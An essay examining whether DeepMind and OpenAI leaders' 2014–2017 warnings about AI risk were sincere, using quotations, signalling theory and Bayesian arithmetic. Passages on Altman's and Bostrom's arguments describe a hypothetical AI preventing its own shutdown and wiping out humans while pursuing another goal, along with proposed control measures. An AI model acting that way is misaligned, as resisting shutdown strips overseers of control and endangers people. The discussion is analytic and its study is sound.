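# How to read what DeepMind's and OpenAI's leaders said about AI risk, 2014–2017: sincerity, hype or fuel for a race

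## What did the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI say about AI risk?

Between 2014 and 2017, the founders of two AI labs, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, said publicly that the technology they were trying to build could do immense harm. A few said it could kill everyone. Most added qualifications, such as that the danger was decades away or that people would stay in control, and they kept working on the technology. Some people read these statements as sincere, carefully worded concern. Others see them as a way to attract money and talent, cover for business as usual, an attempt to shape regulation, or one cause of the race that the speakers said they feared.

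The dispute is based on a few quotations, mostly from 2015, and some of the famous ones are often quoted without the sentence that followed.

### The laboratories and the speakers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Hassabis, who led the company, was a video-game designer as well as an AI researcher. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on the theory of superintelligent machines. Suleyman became head of applied AI after Google bought the company in 2014. *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, a Wall Street Journal report (Mizroch, 2015), gives the price as about $400 million, while *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), gives it as half a billion. The founders made the sale conditional on an ethics board and a ban on military use.

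DeepMind's showpiece at the time was a program that had learned to play seven Atari video games with no instruction except to raise its score, and played three of them better than people. Hassabis was open about its limits. Khatchadourian reported that it still failed hopelessly at tasks that a five-year-old might manage but that required long-range planning or knowledge of the world. Talk of extinction in these years concerned machines far more capable than this program.

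OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company whose donors had committed $1 billion. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher from Google, became research director. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member, explained in *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015) how the group formed. He said Brockman had left Stripe and was asking around for good researchers' names, Altman had grown interested separately, and Musk joined "after many conversations". Brockman is now OpenAI's president (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

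Musk had ties to both companies, since he had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. He met Hassabis at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis visited him at his rocket factory. There Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, according to Readly's *The control key* (2023). If that account is right, Musk heard the warning from the head of DeepMind two years before he began repeating it in public.

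### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. The popular blog Wait But Why (2015) defined it as AI at least as capable as a human "across the board", while the laboratories' founders more often wrote "human-level AI". Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas, as Brundage (2015) defined it in a review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the journal *Futures*. The book popularized the word, though Altman preferred "superhuman machine intelligence", or SMI. Bostrom's central fear is an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI learns to improve itself and soon becomes far more capable than people.

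An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Bostrom worries that a closely related problem, which he calls the control problem, will take longer to solve than AI itself.

The leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI moved quite freely between saying that human-level AI (AGI) could damage society and saying that superintelligence could end the human species. The second claim is much stronger, so how to read a quotation depends partly on whether it is about AGI or superintelligence.

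| Date | Speaker and place | Claim | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Legg, emailed interview | AI is the century's top risk | Nobody has a good estimate of the odds |
| October 2014 | Musk, MIT | AI is probably the biggest existential threat | A guess |
| 2015 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, essay for Edge | Safety deserves very serious thought | Human-level AI will take a generation of researchers |
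| Early 2015 | Altman, two blog posts | SMI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence; governments should regulate it | Probably decades away, though nobody can be sure |
| June 2015 | Altman, Airbnb conference | AI will probably end the world | Half a joke; great companies in the meantime |
| June 2015 | Suleyman, London conference | Existential risk distracts from the real safety issues | AI is a tool that people control |
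| September 2015 | Hassabis, BBC | The concerns are valid and people should debate them now | Decades away; much too early to regulate |
| December 2015 | OpenAI, launch announcement | Human-level AI could do unimaginable damage | The benefits could be as large |
| December 2015 | Altman and Musk, launch interview | AI will surpass human intelligence, and bad actors may use it | Many AIs will keep one another in check |
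| October 2016 | Suleyman, San Francisco conference | People should watch AI's effect on jobs | Large-scale replacement is many decades away |

### Legg in 2011, Musk in 2014

Legg made the bluntest statement by a DeepMind founder in 2011, before the period covered here, in reply to an interviewer who was emailing AI experts to learn how they saw the risks. Asked how AI compared with other existential risks, he called it "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

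Legg's figures for the risk of human extinction are usually read with too little care. He was asked about the consequences of "badly done AI". He replied that human extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but that extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year case he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The figures therefore assume that the AI is badly made and cover only the first year after it arrives, and their tenfold range is so wide that he came close to giving no estimate.

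Vanity Fair (2017) later reported that Legg had "stated flatly" that human extinction would probably occur, with technology playing a part. The quotation omits the opening word "Eventually" and the contrast between one year and a million that came afterward. These cuts made his answer read as a prophecy, when he had stated a truism and then admitted ignorance.

Legg also thought in 2011 that work on the risks needed much more money, but that the larger obstacle was cultural, since few researchers expected human-level AI in their lifetimes. He believed public awareness could do harm as well as good, because once mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Asked whether people should first work out how to make AI provably safe, he saw a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody yet knew what such an AI would look like.

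Musk reached a far larger audience. At an MIT event on 24 October 2014, he told a questioner that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, "it's probably that", meaning AI. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) also quotes him as "increasingly inclined" to favour regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. The comparison people remembered is in the headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Earlier, he had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Musk hedged with "guess" and "probably", but only about whether AI was the biggest threat.

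### The DeepMind founders' joint position

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter on AI research. DeepMind's founders signed it, according to Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*. The letter's key recommendation was research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which it explained by adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This was a call for work on alignment, worded so that people who disagreed about extinction could all sign it.

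The online magazine Edge asked contributors what they thought about machines that think, and DeepMind's three founders replied with an essay, *General Purpose Learning Machines*. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had long been "standing up for the idea" that AI safety and ethics mattered. They answered "It's not" to predictions that human-level AI might be just around the corner. They thought films had encouraged doomsday images and that "the reality is not so extreme". They expected the remaining problems to take "a generation of talented researchers", which would give the field time to come to grips with "many subtle safety and ethical questions".

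The essay does not use the word "extinction" or describe how AI might go wrong. Four years earlier, Legg had given both a ranking and a rough number in emailed answers. Those answers were his alone, while three executives of a Google subsidiary wrote the essay together, so the change in tone is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

### Altman's two posts

Altman published the fullest statement of the period on his personal blog in early 2015, about nine months before OpenAI existed. He said he had meant to write only about remedies, but readers of his drafts convinced him that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid.

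Sam Altman opened *Machine intelligence, part 1* by calling superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other disasters were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate. But he thought they were unlikely to kill everyone, as SMI could, and people already feared them.

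Altman argued that a machine could cause human extinction without malice. Most AI programs, he explained, have a "fitness function", a quantity that the program tries to optimise. Most goals, if one thinks about them long enough, could make use of resources that humans now use, so a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" might wipe people out while pursuing another goal. He compared this to people washing their hands without any ill will towards the bacteria. Altman expected that someone would sooner or later give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing. Even if nobody did, he thought, survival would help with many other goals. He also recalled from his student days in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often satisfy their fitness functions in ways nobody predicted.

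This is a short version of Bostrom's argument, and Altman recommended the book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. The short version doesn't explain why people wouldn't notice the machine going wrong and switch it off. Bostrom's answer, as Khatchadourian summarised it, is that a capable system with even a harmless objective might take steps to ensure that nobody could turn it off. Altman emphasised speed instead. He argued that self-improving software would improve exponentially, on top of exponential gains in computing power and human programming, so progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical". He acknowledged in brackets that it might also be so gradual that people would barely perceive it.

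He was openly unsure when SMI would arrive. Most people in the field felt that it was many years away, and he agreed that it was probably "still somewhat far away", but he had no strong opinion on whether that meant ten years or a hundred. He thought nobody understood human intelligence well enough to tell, and wrote that "we could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away." He closed by calling it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that SMI would be dangerous but believe that it was impossible or "definitely very far off".

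The sequel appeared in the first week of March, going by Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). In Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2* the target is both deliberate misuse, such as an attack on financial markets or air traffic control, and the "accident" of an SMI that behaves unpredictably. He wanted the American government, and every other, to regulate in five ways:

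1. Watch progress. Regulators would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how.
2. Require safeguards during development. Past a certain point, work might have to take place on computers with no network connection, a human might have to approve each round of self-improvement, and outsiders might review parts of the code.
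3. Put rules into the first SMI. It must cause no direct or indirect harm to humanity, it should detect other SMIs under development without acting against them, and beyond that it should have no effect on the world.
4. Give plenty of research money to groups that comply, above all to those working on safety.
5. Begin a longer-term plan for living alongside SMI. The most optimistic version Altman could see was some kind of merger between humans and machines.

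He doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except honest mistakes, because "humans will always be the weak link". He admitted that nobody yet knew how to implement the rules for the first SMI, and called for research to start at once. He expected funding to help enforce the rules, since venture firms and big companies mostly don't want to break major laws. He also wanted "minimal drag on innovation" and, "in an ideal world", rules that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", though he did not say who would decide which were which. He answered the worry that regulation would hand the lead to another country by saying that a little regulation would not overcome America's head start.

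Altman thought SMI could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but wrote that "in my opinion it is not the default case". This is the most pessimistic of these leaders' statements about how AI would turn out. In the same post, he wrote that SMI was "probably still decades away". There is some tension between this and his scorn for people who were sure it was far off, but "probably" leaves open the possibility that it would arrive in ten years. Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic.

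### Two stages in June 2015

Three months later, in an on-stage interview at an Airbnb conference, Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be great companies. People have quoted the remark ever since. Weinberger (2015) gives this wording in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, a list of quotable lines from the talk, which also covered financial bubbles, nuclear power and startup founders. *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, from Tom's Guide, gives a looser version, with "sort of" before "lead" and great companies "created with serious machine learning". Tom's Guide also complains that people usually share only the first half.

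Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged Altman's line "at least partially in jest", and the delivery supports that. The content is harder to dismiss as a joke, because Altman had argued much the same thing at length in March, without jokes. In the same interview he said that if he were president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such work. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, took these remarks seriously enough to report them for the Future of Life Institute, and noted that the sum was four orders of magnitude larger than the institute's own grant programme.

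In the same week, Suleyman told a machine-learning conference in London nearly the opposite. He said existential risk had "become a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". He described AI as a "hugely powerful tool that we control and that we direct", and said people limit its capabilities as they do those of washing machines or tractors. He argued that talk of the threat was overshadowing what AI might do about food insecurity, global warming and inequality. Business Insider's report *Google* adds that he spent several minutes on slides of impending natural disasters, which he presented as the things people should worry about.

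Suleyman was dismissive about extinction, but less so than the opening of Mizroch's article suggests. Mizroch began by reporting that Google's researchers found it "preposterous" to say that AI would destroy everyone. In the quotation further down, Suleyman applied that word to discussions of consciousness and robot rights. When asked why Google kept the membership of its AI ethics board secret, Suleyman said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, the same question.

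### Hassabis in September 2015

Hassabis took a moderate position in a BBC interview that September. In BBC's *Google’s Demis Hassabis*, asked about the warnings of Musk and of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had said that AI could "end mankind", he answers that "there are valid concerns" and that people should debate them now, "decades before there's anything that's actually of any potential consequence", so that they have answers ready. He spoke in similar terms at a news conference covered in TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*, saying "many, many decades away" but "good to start the conversation now".

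He told the BBC that he worried about "unintended things", something the builders might have missed. He dismissed *Terminator* as extremely unrealistic. He thought it was "much too early" for regulation because nobody yet knew what to regulate. Finding out would take a decade of practical work on "how these goal systems should be built, what values should the machines have". He was reassuring, but he also described the alignment problem fairly and admitted that nobody had solved it.

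### OpenAI's launch

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself in softer language than either co-chair had used alone. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the announcement for the team, wrote that AI might in the extreme case match people at virtually every intellectual task. They said it was hard to fathom how much this could benefit society, and "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society" if people built or used it incorrectly. They made no forecast, because AI's history had been too surprising. They did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

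OpenAI's launch-day text, which survives as Brockman and Sutskever (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, expresses the hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase a day later. OpenAI's page now omits "safely" and reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original made safety a limit on openness, so anyone who quotes the current page as the founding promise is quoting a more reckless sentence than the one people read in 2015.

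The co-chairs said more in a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) excerpts. Asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, Altman said, "I expect that it will," and added that everyone would be able to use it, not "just Google". Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit. Altman replied that most people are good and that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He described the danger as a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

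Karpathy saw no threat from AI over the next five or ten years beyond the effects of automation. He had "much more uncertainty" about the far future, and thought biology "a far more pressing domain in terms of destroying the world". He told Fan that OpenAI was "not currently actively working on AI safety" and that much of the planned research looked conventional. He also took Musk's warnings to refer to a timescale of tens or hundreds of years. But according to Business Insider, Musk had once written, in an online comment he later deleted, that robots could start killing people within five years.

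The leaders said less that was new later in the period. Suleyman told a San Francisco conference in October 2016 that society was "many decades away" from large-scale replacement of workers, but that people should "definitely pay attention" (Fortune, 2016). In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers at Asilomar, California, for a meeting that The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) describes as private.

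### The kinds of hedge

The most common hedge was to say that the danger was far off, and almost everyone used it. That view did little to settle what to do. Hassabis and Altman both thought superhuman machines were probably decades away, but Hassabis concluded that regulation should wait, while Altman concluded that governments should agree on a strategy quickly.

Calling AI a tool, as Suleyman did when he compared it with tractors, goes further. It assumes that people could still direct a machine much more capable than themselves, which is what Bostrom and Altman were questioning. "A tool that we control" describes the Atari program well, but for superintelligence it describes an aim. Hassabis was more careful. He told the BBC that AI would be a complementary tool "for a very long time", which leaves open what it might be afterwards.

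DeepMind regularly appealed to the benefits of AI when making its case in public. At the Royal Society in 2015, Hassabis described the company as an Apollo programme with two steps, "solve intelligence" and then "use it to solve everything else", meaning problems like disease, poverty and climate change. Large benefits may be a reason to accept a risk, but they don't reduce it.

Suleyman also argued that nearer problems matter more. This is a claim about what deserves attention, and a person can hold it while believing that the distant danger is real. He still held it eight years later, when the headline of Confino (2023), *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*, quoted him as saying there were "like 101 more practical issues" to talk about. OpenAI's co-chairs, unlike DeepMind's founders, suggested that distributing AI widely would itself be a safeguard. This addresses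 misuse and monopoly, but it does not help much with Altman's indifferent optimiser, which would be no safer if many copies existed.

### Where the leaders disagreed

The eight people seem to have shared little beyond the belief that AI would become very powerful and that its builders should take care. Musk and Altman wanted governments to step in. Hassabis thought that premature, and Karpathy, who worked at the laboratory Musk and Altman chaired, told Fan that he wanted no top-down restraints on research "at least right now". Suleyman called existential risk a distraction three months before Hassabis, his co-founder, called such concerns valid. Legg had ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century.

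Altman's statements in 2015 were not entirely consistent. In March he feared a machine that nobody could control, thought that what happened with the first superhuman machine intelligence would be very important, and called for a new government agency. In December he feared that too few people would control such a machine, and his remedy was a laboratory that would share its results with everyone. OpenAI's announcement contains no call for regulation.

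## How can an outsider tell concern from self-interest?

Altman's shift during 2015 could reflect a change of mind, a change of audience or the start of a new venture, and his public statements are consistent with all three. Arguments about such statements often fail to distinguish between motive (what the speakers believed and why they spoke), function (what the statements did for their companies) and effect (what happened afterwards).

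A single remark can be sincere, profitable and harmful at the same time. When Hassabis told Musk in 2012 to add AI to his list of threats to civilisation, Musk sat silent for almost a minute, according to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and promptly put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor the company. Hassabis may have meant every word, even though the warning brought in an investor. The warning may also have helped lead to OpenAI. Musk became alarmed at the prospect of Google owning DeepMind, tried and failed to raise the money to stop the sale, and went on to found OpenAI with Altman as a counterweight. That would be a harm by Hassabis's own standards, since someone who fears that people will build AI carelessly has little reason to want a second company racing to build it. The link to OpenAI is loose, because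 Fortune (2026) traces Musk's decision to the sale itself, and Musk might have come to the same fear without Hassabis. But even proof that the remark was profitable, or that it backfired, would not show that it was insincere.

Critics often make claims about what talk of AI risk does, and these could be true even if every speaker were honest. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), following the technology critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, argues that talk of an AI takeover diverts attention from the concentration of economic and computing power. Evidence that the speakers were privately afraid would not refute this, but claims about effects need evidence of causation. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused hype and investment. They thought a simpler explanation was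 that ChatGPT attracted the money and the worry followed. That can't explain the worry in 2015, years before ChatGPT.

### When cheap talk is informative

Economists call talk cheap when it has no direct downside for the speaker and commits nobody to anything. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that such talk can still have value, because listeners act on what they hear and the speaker cares what they do.

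Farrell and Rabin give the example of a company that wants to give Sally a demanding job if she is able and an easy one if she is not. Suppose a less able Sally would get a payoff of 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one, while an able Sally would be bored by easy work. She has no reason to lie in either case, so the company can believe her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better, so that even a less able Sally gets 2 from it. She will claim to be able either way, and the company learns nothing from her claim. Farrell and Rabin suggest that a listener start from the usual meaning of the words and ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

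Whether an AI founder's warning is good evidence of concern depends on how investors and regulators respond to it. If a reputation for building something dangerously powerful attracts money, a founder would want that reputation even if it were false. But a founder who didn't believe the warnings would have little reason to give them if they scared off investors and brought in regulators.

Most speakers are somewhere between concern and self-interest. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and whose interests partly match the listener's. In their model, the speaker reports only a range that contains the truth, and talk is more informative when the speaker's and listener's preferences are more alike.

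A case with invented numbers shows why vagueness can survive where precision can't. A founder privately rates the danger of AI between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely in advance, and would like the public to believe a figure 0.1 too high. Exact figures would be useless, since the public would subtract 0.1 and the founder would add it back. But suppose the founder calls any danger below 0.3 "modest" and any danger above it "serious". The public's best guess is the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A founder whose true figure is 0.3 wants the public to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so founders on either side of the line gain nothing by switching words. For a bias *b*, the dividing line *a* must satisfy

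*a* + *b* = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

Once *b* reaches ¼, the line hits zero and the words convey nothing.

A speaker who is partly honest and partly self-interested would therefore probably give a vague warning, so vagueness alone is poor evidence of bad faith. In the model, however, the listener knows the size and direction of the speaker's bias, but with AI founders, people disagree even about the direction.

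Private remarks are not automatically more candid than public ones, since an email to a recruit or a donor can also be a pitch. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) describes a firm that wants bond raters to think it profitable and its union to think it poor. Neither audience can believe what the firm says in private, but both may be able to believe a public statement, because a lie that helped the firm with one would hurt it with the other. A founder who is tempted to play up AI's power to investors and play down its danger to regulators might be in the same position. A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, as when the writer of a reference knows that its subject will read it.

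### What makes a signal costly

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) shows when an action can reveal what words can't. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones ½, and it teaches them nothing useful. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, a more productive worker gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying and 1 by not studying, so she studies. A less productive worker would get only 0.5 by studying, so he doesn't. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the two groups in the same way. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma.

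A sacrifice is evidence of concern only if it would have been a greater sacrifice for someone unconcerned. The $1 billion that donors committed to OpenAI is therefore weak evidence, since a donor who only wanted influence over a powerful technology might have paid as much. The ban on military use that DeepMind's founders demanded from Google is better evidence. Founders who didn't care about the risks would have given up bargaining power for nothing they valued, though the demand counts for less if they never expected Google to honour it. According to Fortune, Hassabis also turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg. That is harder to interpret, because a purely ambitious founder might also have preferred Google for its computers.

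CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition that includes statements for which the sender pays a price only on backing down. It distinguishes four kinds of cost:

- Tying hands: a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs: money spent at the start, for instance on testing facilities.
- Installment costs: payments that fall due later, such as continuing verification of AI systems.
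- Reducible costs: spending up front that the sender can recoup over time, such as investment in more interpretable models.

Most of the leaders' statements from 2014 to 2017 committed them loosely at most, because words like "probably" and "decades" left them plenty of room to back down. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) goes further and argues that declared commitments can't signal ethical intent on their own. They would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour, which an outsider can check only over time. Rosenstock also warns against assuming that a misleading signal was meant to mislead, since that turns every question about meaning into an accusation.

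### What each reading predicts

The readings about the leaders' motives differ on five points that an outsider can check. The claim that the warnings started a race is about effect rather than motive, so it fits every column of this table.

| What to check | Sincere concern | Pitch for money and talent | Safety-washing | Regulatory capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the warnings begin | Before any financial stake | When the company needs funds or staff | When critics need an answer | When there is a lead to protect |
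| Private remarks | The same fears | Danger discussed as a selling point | Safety discussed as an image problem | Rules discussed in terms of rivals |
| Cost to the speaker | Some loss of money, speed or control | None | Little, with promises dropped when they become expensive | Less than the cost to rivals |
| As revenue grows | Warnings continue | Warnings fade once products sell themselves | Reassurance continues | Calls for rules grow louder |
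| Across audiences | Emphasis changes but substance doesn't | Loudest to investors and recruits | Loudest to critics and worried staff | Loudest to legislators |

The timing test is hard to apply. Legg gave his interview in 2011, when DeepMind was already a year old, and Musk had invested in DeepMind before he began warning the public. Altman's posts of early 2015 come closest to passing, since OpenAI did not yet exist. But he may already have been planning it, and only private papers can show how far his plans had gone.

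Changes in what leaders say over time are also ambiguous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, give an example in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It*. They contrast Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence with his 2023 testimony to Congress, which they say left out that threat and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. Between those dates his audience, his company's revenue and the technology had all changed, so the contrast can't isolate one cause. The omission counts a little against the simplest version of regulatory capture, under which a hearing before legislators would be the obvious place to bring up extinction.

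Some of the most commonly cited observations can't distinguish concern from self-interest. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of public statements by the world's 1,000 largest companies, estimated that 62% acknowledged no AI risks and found that developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most. Sincere developers would do this because they know the technology best, but self-interested ones would also do it to make their products sound powerful, improve their reputation or win favourable rules. Building AI while warning about it is just as uninformative, since a worried founder may think it safer to get there first and an unworried one has no reason to stop. Both a frightened founder and a calculating one might also ask to be regulated.

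### An update with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move an opinion. It multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The claim here is that a founder really believed AI might be catastrophic, whatever else he hoped to gain by saying so. The numbers in this example are invented.

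Start with a 40% chance that he believed it. The evidence is a public warning from before he had any AI company. Suppose that 30% of sincere founders would have published one, since most people never write up their fears, and that 10% of insincere founders would have, since they had less to gain at that stage. Then

P(sincere | early warning) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.18 ≈ 67%.

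Now suppose instead that the warning came from a founder who already ran an AI company. Perhaps 80% of sincere founders would give one, and 70% of insincere ones, because by then it is useful:

P(sincere | later warning) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.74 ≈ 43%.

The early warning moved the estimate by 27 percentage points and the later one by 3. Repeated warnings should add little, because a founder who has adopted a line will repeat it whether or not he believes it. After the first statement, the likelihood ratio therefore falls close to 1. Counting each of ten later warnings as fresh evidence would wrongly take the estimate to 72%.

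The result for the early warning depends heavily on the 10% estimate. A sceptic who thinks the founder was already preparing to start a company might use 25% instead, which lowers the result from 67% to 44%. People who disagree about Altman's posts may agree on all the public facts and differ only on this estimate.

### Whether the danger is real

A founder's sincerity is a separate matter from whether AI is dangerous. *If Anyone Builds It* answers the charge that AI leaders spread fear to raise money and status by saying, "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real." The same is true if discussing it is unprofitable. Yudkowsky and Soares want readers to judge arguments about how very capable machines would behave, and they think executives' schemes are no evidence about that. They add that people with no corporate incentives, including themselves,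 were warning of the danger years before these companies existed. They say they told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

Sincere people can also be wrong. Proof that every founder was truly worried about AI would not make the case that it could cause human extinction any stronger or weaker.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that incentives are slight evidence of how far to trust the executives. That evidence matters when a listener has to take someone's word. Readers can check the argument about goals and resources in Altman's post, whatever his reasons for writing it. Legg gave no derivation for his "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", so its value depends on his judgement and on whatever might have biased it.

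In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that laypeople who can't evaluate experts' reasoning consider, among other things, the experts' interests. Interests can distort even a sincere expert's opinion. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. He also shows that one person's agreement with another adds no evidence if the first would repeat the second's view equally often whether it was right or wrong. Musk and Altman both recommended Bostrom's book, so their agreement about superintelligence is weaker evidence than two opinions formed separately.

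The same reasoning limits what anyone can learn by exposing a motive. If a founder would have given the warning whether or not the danger existed, its likelihood ratio is 1 and listeners should ignore it. The motive gives them no reason to think AI is safer than they thought before he spoke.

In the drug study, everyone knew which way the sponsors' money would bias the results. An AI founder's bias could go either way. He might exaggerate the danger to impress investors, or he might sincerely underestimate it because he would otherwise find it hard to continue the work. If he is underestimating it, a listener should assume the risk is higher than his estimate.

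## How were the statements read at the time?

Most people who reacted to the warnings in 2014 and 2015 argued about whether the danger was real, and few questioned whether the speakers believed in it. People began to suspect the speakers' motives mainly when OpenAI launched in December 2015, and even then they doubted the laboratory's generosity more than the sincerity of its founders' fears.

### Safety advocates

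Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, hosted the January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. He invited AI researchers, legal scholars and people who worked on AI safety, groups that were seldom in the same room. He told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had convened an earlier meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in the late 2000s to consider long-term risks. Most of them doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, and some panelists feared that the meeting itself would cause unfounded alarm. In Puerto Rico, by contrast, many prominent researchers signed the open letter. Between the two meetings, deep learning had improved machine vision and speech recognition faster than many of them expected, so the change in mood was partly due to technical progress, whatever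 effect the founders' and Bostrom's statements had.

Musk then pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and academics applied for it. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford helped judge the proposals and later received $1.5 million from Musk. Khatchadourian thought it notable that researchers applied rather than mocked Musk, though applying for a grant is poor evidence that the applicant shares the donor's fears.

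Bostrom's circle thought DeepMind's founders were sincere. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, said their institute was happy that DeepMind was among the companies most likely to build human-level AI, because "they recognize there are some problems." Khatchadourian quoted this remark alongside the conditions DeepMind had placed on its sale to Google.

Bostrom was less happy with the moderate tone that made the subject respectable. Many researchers who had begun to take ethics seriously were thinking about privacy, unemployment and weapons, and he feared that this would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term". He acknowledged that it might also help connect these researchers with those concerned about longer-term risks.

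At the Royal Society in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer who then worked at Google, said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." Hinton founded neither laboratory, so his answer doesn't establish what Hassabis or Altman wanted. But it shows that a researcher could expect harm from AI and keep working on it out of curiosity, without a sales pitch or a plan to make it safe.

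### Researchers who thought the fear mistaken

The sceptics' best-known line came from Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said he didn't worry about dangerous superintelligence for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Khatchadourian quoted the line without naming Ng. A commenter on Hoffman's April 2017 blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* attributed it to Ng and said he had used it on Chinese state television to calm people's concerns.

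Ng's comparison implies that the problem is remote and that people can safely leave it until it is near. Hassabis and Altman broadly agreed that it was remote, but not that it could wait. Their view is supported by Bostrom's worry that the control problem would take longer to solve than AI itself, which Ng's joke doesn't address.

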